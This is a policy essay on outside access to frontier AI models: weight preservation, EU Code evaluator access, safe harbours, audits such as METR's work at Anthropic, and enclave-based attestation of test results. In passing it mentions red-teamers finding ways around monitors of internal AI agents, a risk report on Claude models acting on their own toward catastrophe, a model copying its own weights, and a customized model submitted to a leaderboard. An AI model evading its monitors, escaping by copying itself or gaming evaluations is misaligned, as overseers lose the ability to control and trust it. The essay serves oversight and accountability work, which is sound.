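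The calculation attributes the whole difference between the two versions to safety training. But the released version may also have filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and the developer may have trained the helpful-only version differently in other ways. Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators switch the filters on and off to measure their effect separately. The developer would also need to explain how it made the helpful-only version.

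### Keeping old models runnable

As with a refreshed test suite, researchers who adopt a new test can follow a trend only if they can also run it on older models. To repeat the comparison above, they also need the old helpful-only versions. Bucknall and Trager therefore asked developers to keep older versions available to researchers after releasing newer ones.

Anthropic has made the clearest promise to preserve model weights. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of "all publicly released models" and of models "deployed for significant internal use" for at least as long as the company exists (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, considered this more than any other AI company had promised.

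Anthropic promised to keep the model files, but it didn't promise to let researchers run them. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available rise roughly in line with the number of models. It was exploring ways to preserve access once this became cheaper.

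That is a reasonable explanation for ending a public service, but researchers need much less. A developer could load its old models for a few weeks each year and let approved researchers run their new tests. It would also need to save the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), filters and other settings, because the weights alone don't reproduce the product people used.

Anthropic's promise may not cover the model versions that matter most for safety research. If only a small testing team used a helpful-only model, Anthropic might not count this as significant internal use. Most intermediate checkpoints probably wouldn't qualify. Keeping every checkpoint would be expensive, but a developer could save a few from the main stages of training.

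*On model weight preservation* also raises a safety objection. If a model proved able to help build biological weapons or improve itself, keeping its weights might be reckless, because someone could steal them or the model could copy them elsewhere. An exception for such models seems sensible, but it doesn't weaken the case for keeping the others.

### The EU Code's access rules

The EU Code of Practice gives outside evaluators some of this access, with different rules before and after release. The details are in Measure 3.5 and Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the version that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

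| | Before release (Appendices 3.4 and 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | The new model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | The most capable versions on the market, and their counterparts with the fewest safeguards |
| Reasoning and internals | Where appropriate, hidden reasoning, raw outputs and internal activity | Hidden reasoning, if available |
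| Time and resources | Enough time (20 business days suits most tests), computing power and engineering support | Free access, with no set period |
| Admission | The developer appoints qualified evaluators | The developer publishes its criteria and assesses applications |
| Evaluators' data | The developer needs express permission to store or analyse the prompts and answers | The developer may use the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and needs express permission to train on the prompts or answers |

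The access after release is unusually generous in that a developer that sells a model with strong safeguards must also let some outsiders test a version without them, if it has one. With both versions, evaluators could make the comparison in the worked example. The developer can provide this access over the internet, on its premises or on hardware it supplies.

Measure 3.5 also bars the developer from retaliating legally or technically against evaluators who publish unfavorable findings, for example by suing them or closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant danger to the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure can delay publication for up to 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings,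 and longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

However, the developer decides how many evaluators are "adequate" and whom to admit, and it need not give access after release if it considers the model similarly safe to an older one. Measure 3.5 covers models on the market, so it gives researchers no right to test a retired one. Charnock and colleagues infer from the Code that signatories probably have to provide intermediate checkpoints too. That seems a generous reading, because Measure 3.5 calls for the version with the fewest safeguards, which need not come from an earlier point in training.

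Charnock and colleagues tried to make "adequate" access more concrete by defining three levels. At the first, evaluators can only send prompts, but they can test helpful-only versions and intermediate checkpoints, see hidden reasoning and control the filters, and they have at least 20 business days. The second level adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and more detail about the developer's own tests. The third adds full access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues believe the first level is the minimum under the Code and that leading companies could already offer the second.

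Practice in 2025 fell short of even the first level. Anthropic gave UK AISI and Apollo Research, a testing organization, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. No company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. OpenAI and Anthropic did better when they had the British and American government institutes look for ways around their safeguards. They gave the institutes several versions of the safeguards, along with design details and known weaknesses.

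Charnock and colleagues had access only to public information, and they published in January 2026, seven months before the AI Office could impose fines. Developers' practices may have improved since then. In August, the AI Office asked developers how much access they gave evaluators, but their answers are not public. It is also unclear whether any signatory has published the selection criteria that Measure 3.5 requires.

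### Who gets into developers' programmes

Most company programmes for researchers give them cheaper use of models that are already public. In May 2025, Anthropic described a programme that gave safety researchers free credits but no access to unreleased or experimental models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, reports that OpenAI was starting a 10,000-participant programme for academics. These programmes save researchers money but don't show them what a public model's safeguards hide.

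A few programmes go further. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives vetted organizations more detailed answers on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, but still blocks anything related to making weapons. OpenAI decides whom to admit after reviewing applicants' safety and security controls. Because the programme is for life sciences work and applicants must go through their OpenAI account representative, it does little for an independent tester who isn't an OpenAI customer.

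OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a more ambitious arrangement that would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access. The pilot OpenAI announced in November 2026 appears much more restrictive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026).

Thinking Machines Lab is more open about how it selects researchers. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for work on open-weight models. Its *Safety Research Grants* lists the selection criteria, which include a project's relevance to safety and whether a proposed test measures what it is meant to measure. But researchers can download open-weight models without a grant, so being selected matters much less than it would for a closed model.

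In all these programmes, the company chooses its own examiners. Researchers who hope to get access again have a reason to soften their findings, and the company can favour people whose work is unlikely to embarrass it. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's research could decide on applications, with deeper access for researchers who have earned more trust. They acknowledge that someone would still have to decide what counts as research and how to choose applicants fairly.

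### Protection for researchers outside the programmes

Many researchers test public models without joining any programme, and they can lose their accounts for it. Developers' terms of service usually prohibit trying to get harmful answers or get around safeguards, and safety researchers have to try both. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image model copied existing works. Much of the paper's evidence comes from the team's own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, so it can't show how common suspensions are.

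Under one proposal, AI companies would make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize those researchers' accounts, and would restore any account it had closed by mistake. The company should not be the only judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

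Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, to prevent attackers from posing as researchers. Each institution would have its own access keys and take responsibility for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who use Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a company could decide whom to admit but let independent reviewers hear appeals from people it had suspended. Longpre and colleagues concede that companies could weaken the first option by choosing only a few partners or excluding their critics.

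Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft of it, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of serious safety and abuse risks that don't qualify as ordinary security flaws. In January, the security company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that other companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour builds on a US Justice Department policy on good-faith security research.

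A safe harbour requires little from developers and would protect far more people than an access programme. But it can't replace such a programme, because a protected researcher still sees only the public model. The EU Code's ban on retaliation covers the independent evaluators described in Measure 3.5, but it may not protect someone who opens an account and starts testing. A company's promise can't protect a researcher from criminal charges, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide their own guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbours.

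### When both sides have something to hide

Evaluators also have information to protect, especially their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne formally define a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same sets with the roles reversed. The problem arises when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty.

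A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon would usually create this problem. The evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer is reluctant to share. The developer wants to watch how the evaluator uses it, but would then see the secret test questions.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software detected official test conditions and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when its model is being tested and controls the model throughout. This is one reason the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off OpenAI's servers.

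When Bucknall and colleagues wrote, outside testing was voluntary and a developer could withdraw from it, so evaluators had little power to insist on privacy. The final EU Code improves evaluators' position, though they can't easily confirm that a company follows the limits on using test data. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that could see both sides' material and tell each side only what it needs to know. Developers might resist giving up that much control. Cryptography or secure hardware might eventually serve the same purpose, but the methods were at an early stage.

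Secrecy can also make a test worse. After an early outside evaluation by the organization now called METR, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the testers find more problems if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would prefer to give evaluators more information about the model, even if they sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already knows. A sensible compromise would be for evaluators to discuss their general approach with the developer but keep the questions secret.

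### Theft, misuse and cost

Developers' most serious objection is that deeper access makes a model easier to steal. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture, and access to its internal activity could reveal much more. Casper and colleagues reply that researchers can send their analysis code to the developer's servers and get the results back without holding the parameters. For the most sensitive work, they could work in a secure room at the company. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.

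Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak trade secrets, because AI companies regularly hire each other's staff. This is a fair point about trade secrets but less convincing about theft by a foreign government, which could try to hack or recruit any of the additional people with access. Charnock and colleagues believe companies can probably manage the risks with safeguards from other industries. They may be right, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the effect of different levels of access on theft and misuse as an unanswered question.

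Misuse is a greater worry with helpful-only models, which refuse nothing, because a malicious researcher could use one to plan a cyberattack. Developers can reduce this risk by vetting people, limiting each project to the access it needs and recording what researchers do. Full records would show developers the evaluators' questions, so an intermediary might have to hold the records. The danger also grows with the model's abilities. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for hacking, and a helpful-only version of such a model should probably be available only on the developer's premises.

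The burden seems manageable for companies of this size. Staff would have to prepare the models, answer questions and supervise security. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person to save time. A longer test could delay a release, and the model might change so much in those 20 business days that the results no longer applied to the final version. Evaluators could repeat the most important tests on the final version, which would take much less time than starting again.

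### What to offer first

The best starting point would be to give a small number of evaluators, chosen by an independent board, access to fixed versions of both the released model and its helpful-only counterpart. The evaluators could then measure dangerous abilities and the strength of the safeguards without seeing the parameters or internal activity. Developers should also make old models available to them at regular intervals. Intermediate checkpoints and full internals would be more useful for finding the causes of a problem, and developers could provide them for projects that need them.

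This access would make results more comparable if the same evaluators tested several companies' models on equal terms. If one company provided a helpful-only model and another provided only its public product, the second company's model could look less dangerous because it refused to answer. The AI Office could prevent this by setting a common minimum level of access, and Charnock and colleagues' first level would be a reasonable choice.

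Researchers could also rerun many of the tests in a system card and publish any disagreement. They would still have to trust the developer to provide the model version named in the card, and they would need the developer's records to find any results it had left out.

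## Outside audits of developers' safety claims

An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against evidence such as internal records, staff interviews and the auditor's own tests, whereas an evaluation tests a model. An auditor with access to a developer's records could look for results that the developer left out of its system card and find out whether its staff follow its safety framework.

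Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that the filters had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April of that year. There were 133 million of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An evaluator who sent dangerous requests to the public product would probably have found the filters working, but an auditor who compared the company's logs with its claims about safeguards might have found the gap much sooner.

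### What auditors would examine

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), to which nearly 50 researchers contributed. It calls for independent experts to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. The auditors would also judge a company's systems and practices against its own policies, relevant regulations and industry best practice.

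The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company rather than one model, because a model used only inside the company can still do harm, and a thief could steal a model that had passed every safety test. The evidence would include the models' internals, training processes, governance records, interviews and how the company divides its computing power between projects.

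Some of this evidence is too sensitive for a whole audit team to see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarize it for them. The second method would need care if the developer supplied the AI system, because the company's own model would be summarizing evidence about the company.

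Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only confirming the figures a company had picked, which would make selective reporting harder. The company could correct factual errors in the draft but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, while the public might get only a summary or a redacted version.

Some of the contributors work for organizations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. But Brundage and colleagues also propose checking the auditors through an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The new body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies.

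### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can differ greatly in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What an auditor could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Whether the company's information was true and complete, and most risks outside that system |
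| AAL-2 | The near-term goal for the leading companies | Risks and practices across the company, with more confidential evidence | Whether the company had deceived the auditor about something important |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Some possibility of serious deception |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | That the company had not deceived the auditor about anything material | Whether the available tests can predict how a model will behave |

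METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 is an example of relying on a company's word. METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. But a dishonest company could have given the same answers as an honest one. Such a checklist mainly catches honest mistakes, and perhaps lies that a company would be afraid to put in writing.

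Even a well-supported finding can become outdated within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They would combine periodic deep audits with reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and with automated monitoring of things that change quickly. None of the evaluation reports scored by Staufer and colleagues had such expiry conditions.

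### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough audit-like exercise so far concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models quickly build better models may have little time to notice and fix problems.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, so it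 was checking Anthropic's records more than testing its models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
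|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that included other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates how uncertain the result is. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

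METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, so if the pace had doubled, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without the additional help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

An outsider could not have done much of this work. Public release dates show when customers get a model, but METR could date unreleased models by when most employees began using them. Including the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a one-time jump.

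Access also let METR compare what staff believed with the data. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight. People may well write code much faster but still have to wait for a training run, and many of their extra experiments may fail. The interviews were also inconclusive. One researcher described trying many more ideas because AI could implement them quickly, while another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the acceleration.

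### The public and private versions of a risk report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR could read. Its central estimate there was slightly below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it called an overall speed-up above two "plausible". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

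The public sentence was literally true of the 1.97 figure, but it understated the acceleration and left out how close the company thought it might be. METR found this by reading both versions. Rerunning a published test would not have exposed it, because the problem was the difference between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed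 in current ones.

In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

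### What readers still take on trust

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The missing items include key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

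Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) uses the same finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* to support a warning that AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself. METR may be right, but much of the evidence readers would need to check the finding is redacted from the report.

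Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other companies speed up their own research. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and people who want AI development to slow down have a reason to keep such details private. But Anthropic decided what to remove, and it had a commercial reason to remove more than safety required. A regulator or another evaluator with access to the unredacted version could judge whether the company removed too much.

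Anthropic had also tried this kind of arrangement on a smaller scale. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the risk report, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. Anthropic argued in the risk report that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

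A more serious limit was Anthropic's control over what METR could investigate. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it, and they can't tell whether the result would have embarrassed the company.

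Some evaluators doubt that checking claims should be the priority. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could assess its scientific judgments themselves. Publication would also help companies copy one another's safety methods and make it easier to spot an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator.

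This is a good reason not to treat an auditor's signature as proof of safety. But auditors can already check many simpler claims, such as whether a filter ran on all the conversations it should have covered. METR's November assessment shows how hard it is to publish the evidence when the company being assessed controls most of it.

### Who pays, who selects and who may publish

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it used free computing credits from the company, mostly to analyse data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR credits and access to models. An evaluator that takes no fees can still depend on the companies, because it can't do its most important work without access. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

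Anthropic chose METR and has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its criteria and rules out evaluators that own shares in the company they assess. It also cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge still allows each company to choose a lenient auditor or evaluator.

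The rules on publication have improved. METR wrote its October 2026 review of another part of the August risk report under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report.

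In the same month, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six of them work in Anthropic's offices and that the company can't veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For the November assessment, METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. This right is valuable because readers can't allow for a redaction they don't know about.

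Critics think these arrangements are far too weak. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

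Outside evaluators do seem to have less authority than bank supervisors. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor or cancel an inquiry, but Anthropic stopped METR's check of its computing power. The evidence that evaluators are too close to developers is more mixed. METR criticized Anthropic's reports in May and November, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. However, Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the November team. That person declined, and METR assigned a colleague without the conflict to review the work.

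Brundage and colleagues would address such conflicts with waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and use standard contracts to stop companies from choosing whichever auditor offers the easiest terms. They call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. METR's experience suggests that access needs the same protection as payment. If a law or an industry body guaranteed access, a company could not punish a critical evaluator by withdrawing it.

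### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. All three dispute this. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and that the company had objected to how Korbak did it. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

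Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for leaking secrets, and working with an evaluator does not make every disclosure acceptable. But whatever the truth is, the case could make other employees more guarded, and California's whistleblower protections may not cover an ordinary conversation with an evaluator. An audit contract could reduce the problem by stating which subjects staff may discuss and giving them a confidential way to reach the auditor.

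### Federal proposals on outside testing

Amodei proposed federal legislation in November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers of the most capable models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators time to examine the stronger model.

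In October, Politico published a more modest bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. They also had reason to worry about a clause that would have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite it.

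One argument against requiring auditors to be licensed at first is that few organizations can assess a frontier model, so a slow licensing process could leave developers with nobody to hire. Brundage and colleagues also want the number of auditors to grow quickly, but they would require accreditation. Without some minimum standard, a developer could satisfy a legal duty to be audited by choosing an evaluator who has little expertise or is eager to please.

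David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The phrase usually describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Rules that only large companies could afford to follow might protect Anthropic from smaller rivals, and a company has a conflict of interest when it drafts the terms on which others will examine it. But a government power to block risky training would also bind Anthropic. Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by having a public body, rather than the developers, set the standards for evaluators and assign evaluators to companies.

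### Why separate audits are hard to compare

Auditors can check many more claims than readers of public documents can, because they can look for missing results, compare a private report with the public one and find out whether a safeguard was running. But if auditors judge each company mainly against its own safety framework, their verdicts won't be comparable across companies, because a company that promises less can pass more easily.

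METR's main estimate has a similar limitation, because it compares Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's own past pace. Suppose one company used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and now gains 20, while another used to gain 18 and now gains 27. An auditor could truthfully report that the first had doubled its pace and the second had increased its pace by only half, even though the second was still improving faster. METR warned that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could have exaggerated Anthropic's acceleration in this way.

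Companies are easier to compare when one evaluator examines several of them at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR studied the same risk at each company over the same month, and stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Differences in what each company shared could still affect a comparison, but the study is a much better starting point than four audits by different organizations on different dates.

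METR has also tested the systems that monitor internal AI agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI. At OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for ways around the monitoring and found weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the systems in use, but that METR has not verified this. If auditors tested each company's monitoring with the same set of attacks for the same amount of time, and then retested the fixes, readers could compare the results.

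Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's new arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Auditors also need freedom to follow unexpected evidence, so a fully standardized audit would be a mistake. A sensible compromise would be for every auditor to answer a short list of common questions using the same methods, then spend the rest of its time on whatever looked most worrying at that company.

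## Technical proof that a reported result is true

Cryptography and secure hardware could let anyone check that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, without having to trust an auditor who examined the company's records. They could also let anyone check that the model a developer released is the one it tested, which readers of a system card usually have to assume.

### The wrong Llama on the leaderboard

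In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Its launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. That score came from an "experimental chat version" of the model. The released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), although many scores on the leaderboard were close together.

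The Arena's organizers published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers. The organizers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to please voters, and they changed their rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the old rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But readers could not tell from the name that the score was for a different model from the one they could download.

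Meta had tried many private versions on the Arena, but a single customized entry would have misled readers just as much. Outsiders could run the released model themselves, so they could show that it differed from the version on the Arena. With a closed model, they would have had to trust the company's claim that the two versions were the same.

### Fingerprints of models and tests

A developer can use a cryptographic commitment to identify a specific model publicly without revealing it. The developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single parameter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string or to recover the weights from the string.

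The owner of a secret test can do the same with its questions and scoring code. When the owner retires and publishes the questions, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the owner did not change them after seeing the results.

A fingerprint shows whether two files are identical, but not how similar they are. Developers often quantize a model, storing its parameters less precisely so that it costs less to run. This changes the fingerprint, as would removing all of the model's safety training. The system prompt, filters and sampling settings also affect behaviour, so a useful commitment would cover them too.

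Publishing a model's fingerprint doesn't prove which model produced a score. Meta could have published the correct fingerprint of the released Maverick and still sent the other version to the Arena. The proof also has to show that the tested model matches the published fingerprint.

### A test inside sealed hardware

One way to make the connection is to run the test in an enclave, a sealed environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. This signed statement is called an attestation. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

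Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for safety tests around this idea. If both sides publish their fingerprints in advance, it works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model, and the test owner publishes one of its questions and scoring code.
2. The enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. It creates a public key for encrypting files and a private key for decrypting them, and issues an attestation that covers the software and the public key.
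3. Both parties check the attestation. The developer then encrypts its weights with the public key and uploads them, and the test owner does the same with its questions and code.
4. The enclave decrypts both uploads, calculates their fingerprints and runs the test. Neither party sees the other's secrets.
5. The enclave signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the score, and publishes it in a public log.
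6. Anyone can check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those from the first step.

The developer can later serve the model to customers from another enclave, which stops if the model's fingerprint doesn't match that of the tested model. Each reply then comes with evidence of which model wrote it and how that model scored. In the Llama case, a signed result would have carried the experimental version's fingerprint, and anyone who had downloaded Maverick could have seen that it didn't match their copy's.

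Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic conversations. Amazon's enclaves couldn't use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models, so they ran a quantized copy of the model on ordinary processors.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
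|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Rate of toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that increase came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, which alone cost about 22 times as much, and running the work in the enclave then roughly doubled the cost.

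The gap in accuracy also matters. The GPU ran a more precise copy of the model with room for longer text. The enclave can quantize a model itself and sign a statement linking the fingerprints of the original and the smaller copy, which proves that one was made from the other. It doesn't prove that the two are equally capable or safe.

### The first test of a commercial model

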